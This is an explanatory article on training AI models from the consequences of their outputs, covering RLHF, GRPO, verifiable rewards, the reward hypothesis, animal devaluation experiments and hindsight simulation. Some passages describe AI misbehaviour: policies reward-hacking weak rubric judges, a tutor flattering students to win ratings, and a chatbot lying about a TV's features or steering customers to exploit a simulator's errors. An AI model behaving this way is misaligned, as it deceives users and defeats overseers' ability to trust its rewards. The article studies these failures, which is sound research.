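# Learning from Consequences: Training AI Systems on What Their Outputs Lead To

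## How assistants are trained on ratings and rewards

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. An AI assistant is a language model that a developer has trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a person or program scores it, and the training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score usually comes before anyone has acted on the output. Learning from consequences would mean training on what happens afterwards, such as whether software the model repaired kept running or whether a patient who followed its advice got better.

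Suppose a student asks an AI tutor for help with a quadratic equation. The tutor can write out the full answer, or it can give a hint and leave the rest to the student. The student rates the reply within a minute and sits the exam three months later. The full answer may well get the better rating because it finishes the homework. The hint may do more for the exam, although some students get nowhere with a hint. If a developer trains the tutor on ratings, it will learn to give replies that get good ratings. What would it take to train it on exam results instead, and would students be better off?

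### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. Textbooks write it π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. A tutor that gives the full answer to seven in ten students stuck on a quadratic has a policy of 0.7 for the full answer and 0.3 for the hint in that state. A reward is the single number that the training algorithm receives for an output or a sequence of outputs. Where rewards arrive over many steps, the algorithm tries to raise their weighted sum, which is called the return:

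$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. The discount compounds with each step, so if one step is a day and γ is 0.99, an exam grade 90 days away counts for about 40 percent of its full value. If γ is 0.9, it counts for less than a ten-thousandth.

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) illustrates the standard reinforcement learning setting with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Each action changes the temperature, which becomes the next state. By contrast, when developers train an assistant on human ratings, its reply usually has no effect on the next prompt. Each prompt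 comes from a dataset, the whole reply counts as one action, and the episode ends once the reply is rewarded. Developers usually set the discount factor, γ, to 1, which would give later rewards the same weight as immediate ones, but the episode has no later rewards.

One can also treat every token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues do in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024). The state is then the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each action only adds a token to the end. Under either description, the policy's environment contains only text and does not include the student.

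### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers turned to human ratings because many goals are hard to write as a formula. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a funny reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which outputs they prefer, and developers train a second model to predict their answers.

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, a team of about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good replies, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. These data are noisy, since two contractors agreed on a pair only about 73 percent of the time.

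The usual way to handle such disagreement is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of contests. It assigns every output y to a prompt x a hidden score r, and makes the probability that a rater prefers one output over another depend on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

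Suppose the tutor's full answer has a score of 1.7 and its hint has a score of 0.9. The gap is 0.8, and the formula gives a 69 percent chance that a rater picks the full answer. Adding ten to both scores would not change that probability. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a score of 1.7 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other replies to the same prompt.

The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and a reply and outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log P(winner ≻ loser) over all the pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose the full answer and 1.17 if the rater chose the hint, and the larger loss moves the scores further. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that this approach assumes that a number can express what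 the user wants and that a neural network can approximate the function that assigns the number. Once trained, the reward model can score any amount of text that no person has read.

The last stage trains the assistant itself, now the policy π, to do well by the reward model without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

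Here π_ref is the assistant before this stage of training. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's outputs, and β sets its weight. With β at 0.1, a reply that the new policy gives eight times as often as the old one loses about 0.2 from its reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgment. It was trained only on the kind of text that the raters saw, and a policy that moves far from such text can produce poor replies that still score highly.

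### How a score changes the model

The algorithms that carry out this maximization nearly all rest on one formula, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and J for the expected reward. The factor ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters so that output a becomes more likely. A is the advantage, a number for how much better the output did than usual. A positive advantage makes the output more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing.

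In Lambert's derivation of the formula, the probability of a whole course of events is a product: the probability of the starting situation, times that of each action, times that of each response from the world. Only the action terms remain in the gradient, because the model's parameters do not affect how the world responds to a given action. The algorithm therefore works without a theory of how hints affect exams, using only outputs, their probabilities under the model, and a number for each output, such as an exam grade. The grade may carry little information about any one hint, however, because a great deal else happens to a student in three months.

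The formula also assumes on-policy data, meaning outputs from the current version of the model being trained. PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, relaxes this slightly by taking several training steps on each batch of outputs. It weights each output by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Once that ratio has moved too far from 1 (typically by 20 percent), PPO removes the incentive to move it further.

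The raw reward could serve as A, but it would make the updates noisy. If every reply to a prompt scores between 0.3 and 1.7, training raises the probability of every sampled reply, the better ones slightly more, and it takes many samples for the difference to show. Subtracting a baseline, roughly the expected reward in that state, removes much of this noise. It leaves the average direction of the update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on which output the model chose.

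PPO estimates the baseline with another trained network, typically as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without that network and so roughly halves the memory and computation, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

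$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Say the tutor writes four replies to the quadratic question. Their mean reward is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

| Reply | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with every step | 1.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| Full answer, result only | 1.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Hint that names the method | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
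| Question back to the student | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

The update makes the first reply much more likely and the last much less likely. The hint has a decent positive reward but still becomes less likely, because the other replies in its group scored higher on average. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, whether or not it affected the score.

### Checkers in place of raters

For tasks whose outputs a program can check, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with that program. A team including Lambert named the method in 2024. In Lambert's examples, the checker extracts the final answer to a sum of prime numbers and compares it with 77, or runs a short Fibonacci function and tests whether the tenth value is 55. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, though some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests. The rest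 of the training process stays the same. If one of four attempts passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible. A program takes almost no resources to run, returns the same score every time, and can't be swayed by flattery. The guide adds that the checker is hard to game only "when the proxy equals the goal." For the tutor, the proxy and the goal differ. A program can easily check the roots of the quadratic, but it would give a correct full answer 1 and a good hint 0, because a good hint doesn't contain the roots.

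Open-ended tasks like this are now often graded with a rubric instead. A person or a model writes a list of criteria for the prompt, and a language model judges the reply on each one. The training software then combines the verdicts into one number, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. A rubric for the tutor could include "does not give away the answer," which would at least stop the checker from penalizing hints, but would also build in somebody's belief that hints work. The judge can also be unreliable. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained against weak judges kept gaining reward after their scores from a stronger panel had levelled off.

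Developers often combine these methods. DeepSeek trained its 2025 model R1 with a long stage of reinforcement learning on checkable reasoning problems and a final stage that used both checkers and preference-based reward models. For its V4 series of 2026, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in different domains, using imitation and then GRPO. It then merged these specialists into one model through on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own outputs and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each token. Lambert finds the same broad approach at several other companies, with nine specialists used for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

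### When the signal arrives

The methods differ a good deal in where the number comes from and rather little in when it comes.

| Source of the signal | When the signal exists | What has not happened yet |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor compares replies | After the contractor reads them | The student has not seen the reply, and may never see it |
| Reward model scores a reply | When the reply is complete | No person has read the reply |
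| Program checks an answer or runs tests | When the check finishes | No one has relied on the answer or the code |
| Language model applies a rubric | When the judge has processed the reply | No person has read the reply |
| Student rates the tutor | Within a minute of reading | The student has not tried a similar problem alone, or sat the exam |

The contractor and the student both give an immediate rating, a judgment made at the end of an interaction, before its consequences are known. A developer could instead ask for ratings after the outcome, or train continuously on what live users do, but the standard pipeline includes neither.

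On longer tasks, scoring happens later. A coding agent may work for hours, reading error messages as it goes, before the checker runs. If the agent's edits break the build during that time, the failure can affect both what the agent does next and its final score, but a crash in the finished product a month later affects neither.

Early in the InstructGPT project, OpenAI's researchers asked contractors to mark outputs as potentially harmful. They stopped because this "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used," according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors instead recorded whether an output contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant, which they could judge from the text alone.

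## What separates a consequence from a reward

A student's exam result is a consequence of tutoring. The number that a training algorithm receives is a reward, and a good deal has to happen before the one becomes the other. In full, the path from a tutor's hint to a change in the tutor runs like this:

output → human action → outcome → record → evaluation → reward → update

An AI tutor gives a student a hint, and the student acts on it, perhaps by trying the problem again. The outcome is whether the student can solve quadratics in an exam three months later, and the record is the grade the exam board enters. Somebody then judges whether that grade is good for this student. A developer turns the judgment into a number, and the training algorithm uses it to change the model's parameters.

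Errors can enter at every step. A student who never reads the hint may still pass, and the tutor gets credit for advice that nobody used. A student who does use it also has a teacher, friends and luck with the questions, so the outcome has many causes besides the hint. The record also has gaps. If the tutor's hints drive weak students to drop the course, those students get no grade, and the average grade goes up. Even a complete record wouldn't determine how good the outcome was, since a C may delight one family and disappoint another. Turning that judgment into a number discards the reasons for it. The update can then reinforce the wrong thing, such as a confusing sentence in a reply that scored well overall.

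### Placing the hard cases

Developers can take the training signal from almost any point on this path, and people who talk about learning from consequences often mean different points.

| Signal | Where the developer takes it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Human action, straight after the output | What the user went on to do with the reply |
| Passed unit test | The output, run in a test environment | Whether the code works for its users |
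| Code edit still in place a week later | Human action, since nobody removed the edit | Whether anybody looked at it |
| Resolved forecast | Record of an outcome | What people did because of the forecast |
| Patient's recovery | Outcome | Whether the advice had anything to do with it |
| Simulated outcome | A prediction standing in for the outcome | Whether the world would behave like the simulation |
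| Written report of harm | Record, usually with an evaluation mixed in | How many people came to harm and wrote nothing |

The thumbs-up is hard to classify. It technically meets the definition of a consequence, because it is a real event that the output helped to cause, but developers collect it only as an estimate of whether the reply helped, at a time when the user often can't know. Running a unit test is also a real event, but the programmer wrote the test to predict how the code would later behave in use.

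If a model forecasts rain and it rains, the model can learn from a real outcome, but the forecast didn't cause the rain. The forecast's consequences are what people did because of it, such as carrying umbrellas or cancelling picnics. Since the forecast doesn't affect the weather, nobody has to work out what would have happened without it. A forecast that a bank will fail is different, because it may start the run that ruins the bank. Advice is much harder to learn from than a weather forecast. When a chatbot advises a patient with a cold and the patient recovers, it's hard to tell whether the advice helped, because most colds get better whatever the chatbot recommends.

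### Is it only reward learning under another name?

A sceptic could accept all of this and reply that the learner only ever meets the last two steps, the reward and the update. The argument has three premises:

1. To change a policy, an algorithm needs a direction. It has to make some outputs more likely and others less.
2. A direction implies a ranking, because raising one output at another's expense treats it as better.
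3. If a ranking meets certain axioms, one can write it as a single number whose expected value is higher for better policies.

It would follow that anyone who trains a system on consequences is maximizing a reward, whether or not they have written it down.

The idea goes back to Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. His reward hypothesis proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one received number. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes the different and bolder conjecture that intelligence and its abilities arise in the service of maximizing reward. The paper defines reward as "a special scalar observation" and allows almost anything to determine it, including clicks, thumbs-ups, delayed surveys and remarks in ordinary language. Under this definition, an exam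 grade is a reward once someone assigns it a number.

AlphaZero learned Go from a reward that was 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and it discovered new opening sequences that way. In Go, unlike in tutoring, the rules determine who has won and winning is the goal, so the outcome, the record, the evaluation and the reward are practically the same thing.

For policies, the premise about direction follows almost directly from arithmetic, because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so making a hint more likely makes something else less likely. But a system can also learn from a consequence without changing what it does. Suppose the tutor includes a world model that predicts exam grades from the help a student received. A failed exam can improve those predictions as much as a passed one. The training signal is still a number, the prediction error,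 but it ranks predictions by their accuracy rather than hints by their worth. The system needs to rank outcomes only when it chooses a hint.

A clear direction at every step also doesn't guarantee an overall ranking. Suppose three teachers give feedback on whether the tutor should offer hints, worked examples or questions. The first prefers them in that order, the second prefers examples to questions to hints, and the third prefers questions to hints to examples. Two of the three prefer hints to examples, two prefer examples to questions, and two prefer questions to hints. A tutor that followed the majority would have a clear direction each time, but it would move from questions to examples to hints and back to questions, so there is no best policy.

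### The axioms behind a single number

The premise about axioms has a precise answer. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a reward can express. They start with preferences over histories, meaning sequences of what an agent observes and does, and over gambles between histories. Four of their axioms come from the theory of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

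- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or the two are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. The three teachers' majority breaks this axiom.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true after mixing each of them with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.

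Preferences that satisfy all four conditions have a utility function u, and the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher expected utility. If the reward for each step is the change in the utility of the history so far, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened up to that step, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute it.

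Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step. For this they need a fifth axiom, which amounts to requiring that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where t is a step and h is whatever follows it. A step may add a fixed amount and shrink the importance of what comes after, but it may not reverse which continuation is better. The theorem is that a Markov reward (with a discount that can vary from step to step) exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

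Ordinary goals break the fifth one. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A tutor offers a simpler case. It teaches two lessons, each either by factoring (F) or by the quadratic formula (Q), and the school only asks it to use the same method both times. Let x be the reward for the method in the first lesson and y the reward in the second. Then

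$$(x_F + y_F) + (x_Q + y_Q) = (x_F + y_Q) + (x_Q + y_F)$$

The left side is the sum of the two consistent tutors' rewards, and the right side is the sum of the two inconsistent tutors' rewards. If both consistent tutors earn the maximum, the right side must equal twice the maximum, so both inconsistent tutors earn it too. Therefore, no choice of rewards can give the maximum to only the consistent tutors.

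To test whether such cases are contrived, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in small worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets were tasks that no Markov reward could express. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a reward designed for one school might not carry over to the next.

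Letting the reward in the second lesson depend on the method used in the first solves the problem. Many real outcomes also depend on the whole course of events. For example, a hint that may help a student on the first problem may, if given again on the fiftieth, keep the student from ever working alone. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) also considers tasks that concern what remains possible as well as what happens. One such task would be to ensure that the student can always carry on without the tutor.

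Limits on averages cause a different problem, which more memory doesn't solve. Suppose a school wants the highest possible marks provided that students' confidence doesn't fall on average. Program A raises marks by 1 point and leaves confidence alone. Program B raises marks by 5 but lowers confidence by 1, so the school must prefer A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether each student gets program C, which raises both marks and confidence by 1. If the other students get B, average confidence stays level and average marks rise by 3. If they get A, average marks rise by only 1. The school now prefers B to A, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct an example of the same form and conclude that goals with constraints of this kind fall outside the hypothesis. Plenty of regulators set limits on averages, though one can call a school that does so irrational.

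In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to Silver and colleagues that most real tasks have several objectives and that an agent should receive a separate reward for each. A weighted sum of these rewards can miss good compromises. Suppose three tutors get scores out of 10 for exam results and for how independent their students become: 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4. With weight w on exams and 1 − w on independence, the first two tutors total 10w and 10(1 − w), and at least one of these totals is always 5 or more. The third tutor always totals 4, so no weighting selects that tutor. A school could still select the third tutor with a single number by taking the lower of each tutor's two scores, so the example counts against weighted sums but not against single-number rewards in general.

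Their case of strict priorities is harder to answer. If safety always comes first and marks only break ties, no gain in marks can make up for even the smallest loss of safety. That violates continuity, and no single number can represent the ordering when both quantities vary smoothly. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose parts can't be compared or can't be traded off against each other.

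So the sceptic is right about a large class of goals, provided the reward can depend on the whole history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that the hypothesis is true whenever the goal is a fixed behavior, because the reward can be +1 for the desired action and −1 for any other. But whoever writes that reward must already know what the tutor should do in every situation, which is what the exam results were supposed to show.

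Bowling and colleagues also extend their theorem to cases where the designer observes more than the agent does. For example, a developer with access to the exam office can compute a numerical reward from the grades and pass only that number to the tutor. The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists for preferences of the right kind, but the tutor still doesn't see the grades or anything else about the exam.

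### What one number leaves out

The gap is widest with a pass/fail reward. The information it carries, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where p is the chance of a pass. This reaches its maximum of one bit when passes and failures are equally likely. At a pass rate of 10 percent it is 0.47 bits, and at 1 percent only 0.08, since the learner could have guessed the result nearly every time. Thousands of attempts can add up to a lot of information, but slowly. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that when the model is learning from a pass/fail reward alone, the signal-to-noise ratio of one sample's contribution to the update can't exceed the square root of the pass rate. At 1 percent that is a tenth, so it takes on the order of a hundred samples before the signal is as large as the noise.

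A finer reward scale has limited benefit. An exam mark from 0 to 100 could carry up to 6.7 bits, but the policy gradient uses it only as a multiplier on a direction that comes from the model's own output. A mark of 43 can make the hint that preceded it less likely, but it doesn't show what the student misunderstood or which hint would have worked better.

Two repairs to a shop's software could both score 0 even though one deleted customers' records and the other failed because a server happened to be busy. A programmer who read the logs would rerun the second repair but never write the first again. The reward alone gives the algorithm no basis for treating them differently. Different kinds of success can also earn the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that every policy that produces only passing outputs earns the maximum expected reward, whether it repeats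 one output or spreads its probability over all passing outputs. If the reward were based on passing an exam, a hint that taught the student the method would score the same as one that taught the student to spot the examiner's favorite question.

Written feedback keeps some of the information that a scalar reward loses. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two replies, one correct but redundant and the other compact but full of typos. Both criticisms might become a reward of 0.8, though they call for different corrections. A method that trains on the criticism itself at least has access to that difference.

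Vamplew and colleagues observe that an agent that has only ever received a total reward also has no basis for adapting when the makeup of that total changes. If a school stops prioritizing exam marks and starts prioritizing independence, a tutor that had tracked the two separately could switch at once. Psychologists have used such changes for decades to find out what an animal has learned from its rewards.

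### What the rats had learned

Around 1900 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. The cats escaped faster with practice. Thorndike explained this with the law of effect, which says that when a response leads to satisfaction, its connection to the situation grows stronger, so the animal becomes more likely to repeat it there. On this account, food strengthens the link between seeing a lever and pressing it but isn't part of that link, so the animal doesn't need to learn that pressing produces food. The policy gradient works similarly, since the reward scales the update but the update doesn't record what earned the reward.

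Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested this in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. The rats got the two foods on separate days in one experiment and in strict alternation within each session in another. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food the lever had earned, and the control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe the method in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. The rats ate sucrose pellets without pressing the lever for them, then received injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill.

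Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivered food. If pellets had still arrived, even a rat that knew nothing about the lever's effects would have slowed down, because each press would have produced food it now found nasty. Without pellets, a rat could connect the lever with the aversion only by remembering which food the lever used to produce.

In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the controls. Both groups had been ill, so illness in general can't explain the difference, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats had evidently learned what pressing produced, as well as a tendency to press.

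Later experiments distinguished knowing an action's outcome from evaluating that outcome. Balleine and Dickinson gave thirsty rats a single session of pressing a lever for sucrose, followed by one injection that made them ill. Only the rats that tasted sucrose again before the test pressed less during it. It seems a rat could know that the lever gave sucrose, and have been ill after sucrose, without yet treating sucrose as bad. Robert Rescorla, another American psychologist, found a drop in responding without the second taste. Balleine and colleagues traced at least part of the disagreement to the action's position in the sequence leading to sucrose. In their 2005 experiment, rats had to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, to get sucrose. After one injection, rats performed the action nearest the sucrose less often, but they performed the earlier action less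 often only if they had tasted sucrose again.

Training length may also matter. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to respond to devaluation after moderate training but may keep pressing for food they no longer want after extensive training. Psychologists call the flexible behavior goal-directed and the persistent behavior a habit. The evidence for this shift is mixed. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite contrary findings in rats, and five attempts to create habits in healthy people by overtraining failed.

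### Model-free and model-based learning

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to describe the difference. A model-free learner keeps a running value for each action and nudges it toward the rewards that follow:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r - Q(a)\bigr)$$

Here α is the size of the nudge. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to, along with how good each result is, and computes the action's value when it needs it:

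$$Q(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose a press always produces a pellet, and a pellet is worth 1. After training, the model-based and model-free learners both value pressing at 1. Illness then lowers a pellet's worth to −1. The model-based value of pressing becomes −1 before the rat touches the lever again, while the model-free value is still 1. With α at 0.1, the model-free value falls to 0.9 after one unrewarded press and 0.81 after two, but it falls just as fast in a control rat that dislikes the other food. A purely model-free learner would therefore show no difference between Adams and Dickinson's groups.

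The match between habits and model-free learning is only approximate. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) reviews more recent accounts in which habits grow through repetition, whether or not a reward follows. An assistant that has given ten thousand full answers might keep giving them just because it has given so many.

PPO and GRPO are model-free in the technical sense, because neither algorithm learns to predict what an output will lead to. An assistant trained with them still knows something about consequences, because the text it learned from before reinforcement learning includes many descriptions of students, exams and bad advice. Whether it uses that knowledge when it chooses a reply depends on the trained model and can't be inferred from the algorithm being model-free.

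### A devaluation test for AI systems

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a version of the experiment for language-model agents. The paper is concerned with compulsive behavior in people, but the design is useful here too. The experimenter rewards two identical copies of an agent for giving certain responses to certain cues, stopping early with one copy and continuing far longer with the other. The experimenter then removes the outcome's value, either by cutting its reward to zero in a separate phase without explanation or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The test that follows gives no feedback, so the agent can't learn anything new from it.

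The links between the tutor's actions and their outcomes should be ones that no textbook describes. Suppose that students who get one style of hint earn a blue certificate and students who get another style earn a green one, with equal rewards for both. The tutor sees the certificate after each lesson. The developer then tells the tutor that blue certificates no longer count, and tells a control copy that green ones no longer count. A tutor that has only had its hints reinforced will keep using both styles, but one that has learned which certificate each style leads to will avoid the style that earns the worthless one. Its control copy will avoid the other style.

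The tutor couldn't pass in a standard pipeline because the certificate never enters its input. The model can learn in training what an output led to only if it sees that output together with the outcome, or a record of it.

A language model might also pass without having learned anything in training, by working out the right answer from written instructions that say blue certificates are worthless. Schulz and Scheuber check for this with a "told copy", which is the same model before training, with the training history placed in its input as text. If the told copy behaves like the trained one, the experiment can't show that training on outcomes taught the agent anything a description wouldn't have.

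Failures are also ambiguous, because the agent may lack the goal or only the ability to pursue it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore begins with ordinary capability tests. It also looks for information about the goal in the model's internal activity. A second behavioral test would keep the certificates valuable but swap the hints that lead to them. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) explains that neuroscientists treat sensitivity to a change in either an outcome's value or what leads to it as a sign of goal-directed control.

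### Reward as reinforcer and reward as goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model trained on reward will not necessarily seek reward. In policy-gradient training, a reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, or as Turner puts it, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent." Reward can have this effect without ever becoming the agent's goal.

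Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern trash, bins and arm movements. The robot may later learn that the button drives its training. On Turner's account, it still has no motive to press the button, because training has never reinforced pursuing it. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward over the finished task when it can have only one.

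Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favors robots that seek red objects as much as robots that seek reward. Evolution similarly selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care about many other things.

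The argument doesn't cover every algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of them. A planner that predicts the reward of each possible action and takes the one with the highest prediction is designed to pursue predicted reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer, and suspects that much depends on how far a system searches through options while running. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the state an agent steers toward from the metric its trainer uses to judge success. For example, exam grades could be the metric that shapes a tutor without becoming the state the tutor aims for.

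Part of Turner's original case was that an agent would form other goals before it had any concept of reward. Turner withdraws this argument in a follow-up, because a language model has already read about reward when reinforcement learning starts, and training could strengthen any reasoning about reward that it already does. Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than in 2022, but still not the default result.

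An AI tutor trained on exam results could end up pursuing the student's understanding, the grade in the database, the examiner's approval or the reward itself. As long as these rise and fall together, a developer can't use the training rewards to tell which one the tutor is pursuing. The developer needs a test that separates them, such as a choice between teaching a student who will never sit the exam and securing a high grade for one who has learned nothing.

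## Judging an output before and after its outcome is known

A student who rates an AI tutor's reply within a minute is predicting, from how clear the explanation seemed, that the next problem will probably go well. The tutor supplied most of the evidence for that prediction. If it ends its reply with "you've clearly got the hang of this," the student may expect a better grade without having learned any more algebra. Training on immediate ratings rewards the tutor for this reassurance just as it does for a good explanation.

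A developer could wait for the grades and ask the students again, or show raters a simulated outcome before they rate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed the second approach in *RLHS*, and their definitions specify how an output can corrupt a forecast.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

In their setting, a person first consults an AI system and then acts alone. The person's utility depends only on what happens after the consultation, which ends at step k:

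$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

Here s_t is the state of the world, a_t is what the person does, and θ stands for the person's preferences, which the system doesn't know in advance. Let z be the person's state of mind when the consultation ends, including everything they now believe. EU(s, z) is the expected utility if the world is in state s and the person acts on state of mind z. The foresight value averages this over the person's own beliefs b about the world, and the hindsight value averages it over the beliefs P of a separate world model:

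$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s,z)\right] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[EU(s,z)\right]$$

In the foresight value, z affects both what the person will do and how well they expect it to turn out, whereas in the hindsight value it affects only what they will do.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and no set in the shop has it. A chatbot claims that the cheapest set does, and the shopper is 90 percent convinced. If a suitable set is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the lie has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer would have a value of 0, because the shopper would leave with nothing. Under a world model with the correct specifications, the shopper still buys the set after hearing the lie, so the lie has a hindsight value of −1, while the honest answer still has a value of 0. Training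 on foresight therefore rewards the lie, which training on hindsight would penalize.

### Simulating what happens next

Real outcomes take time, and some of them harm people. Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) therefore uses language models to play out what follows the conversation. In the shopping version, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Interaction: a simulated customer asks the chatbot about a feature they require. The chatbot has the specifications of three products, and the customer doesn't.
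2. Simulated decision: a language model playing the customer reasons about the conversation, then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. Simulated outcome: the world model reveals whether the purchase has the required feature.
4. Rating: the customer, who now knows the outcome, says which of two chatbots gave the better service.
5. Training: a standard algorithm trains the chatbot on these preferences. Liang and colleagues used PPO with a reward model and also direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

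Without the third step, this would be ordinary training on immediate ratings.

The method works only if the output being judged doesn't influence the world model. If the world model's prompt included the chatbot's claim about 8K, it might simulate an 8K set being delivered, and the lie would be rewarded again. A developer can prevent this by leaving the conversation out of the prompt. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the world model are then tolerable, because the chatbot has no incentive to distort something it can't affect.

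That argument works better for false claims than for steering. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that every set from one brand has 8K. The chatbot can't change this prediction, but it can get good ratings by sending customers to that brand. The rater also still remembers the conversation, so the chatbot might talk a customer into being content with 4K.

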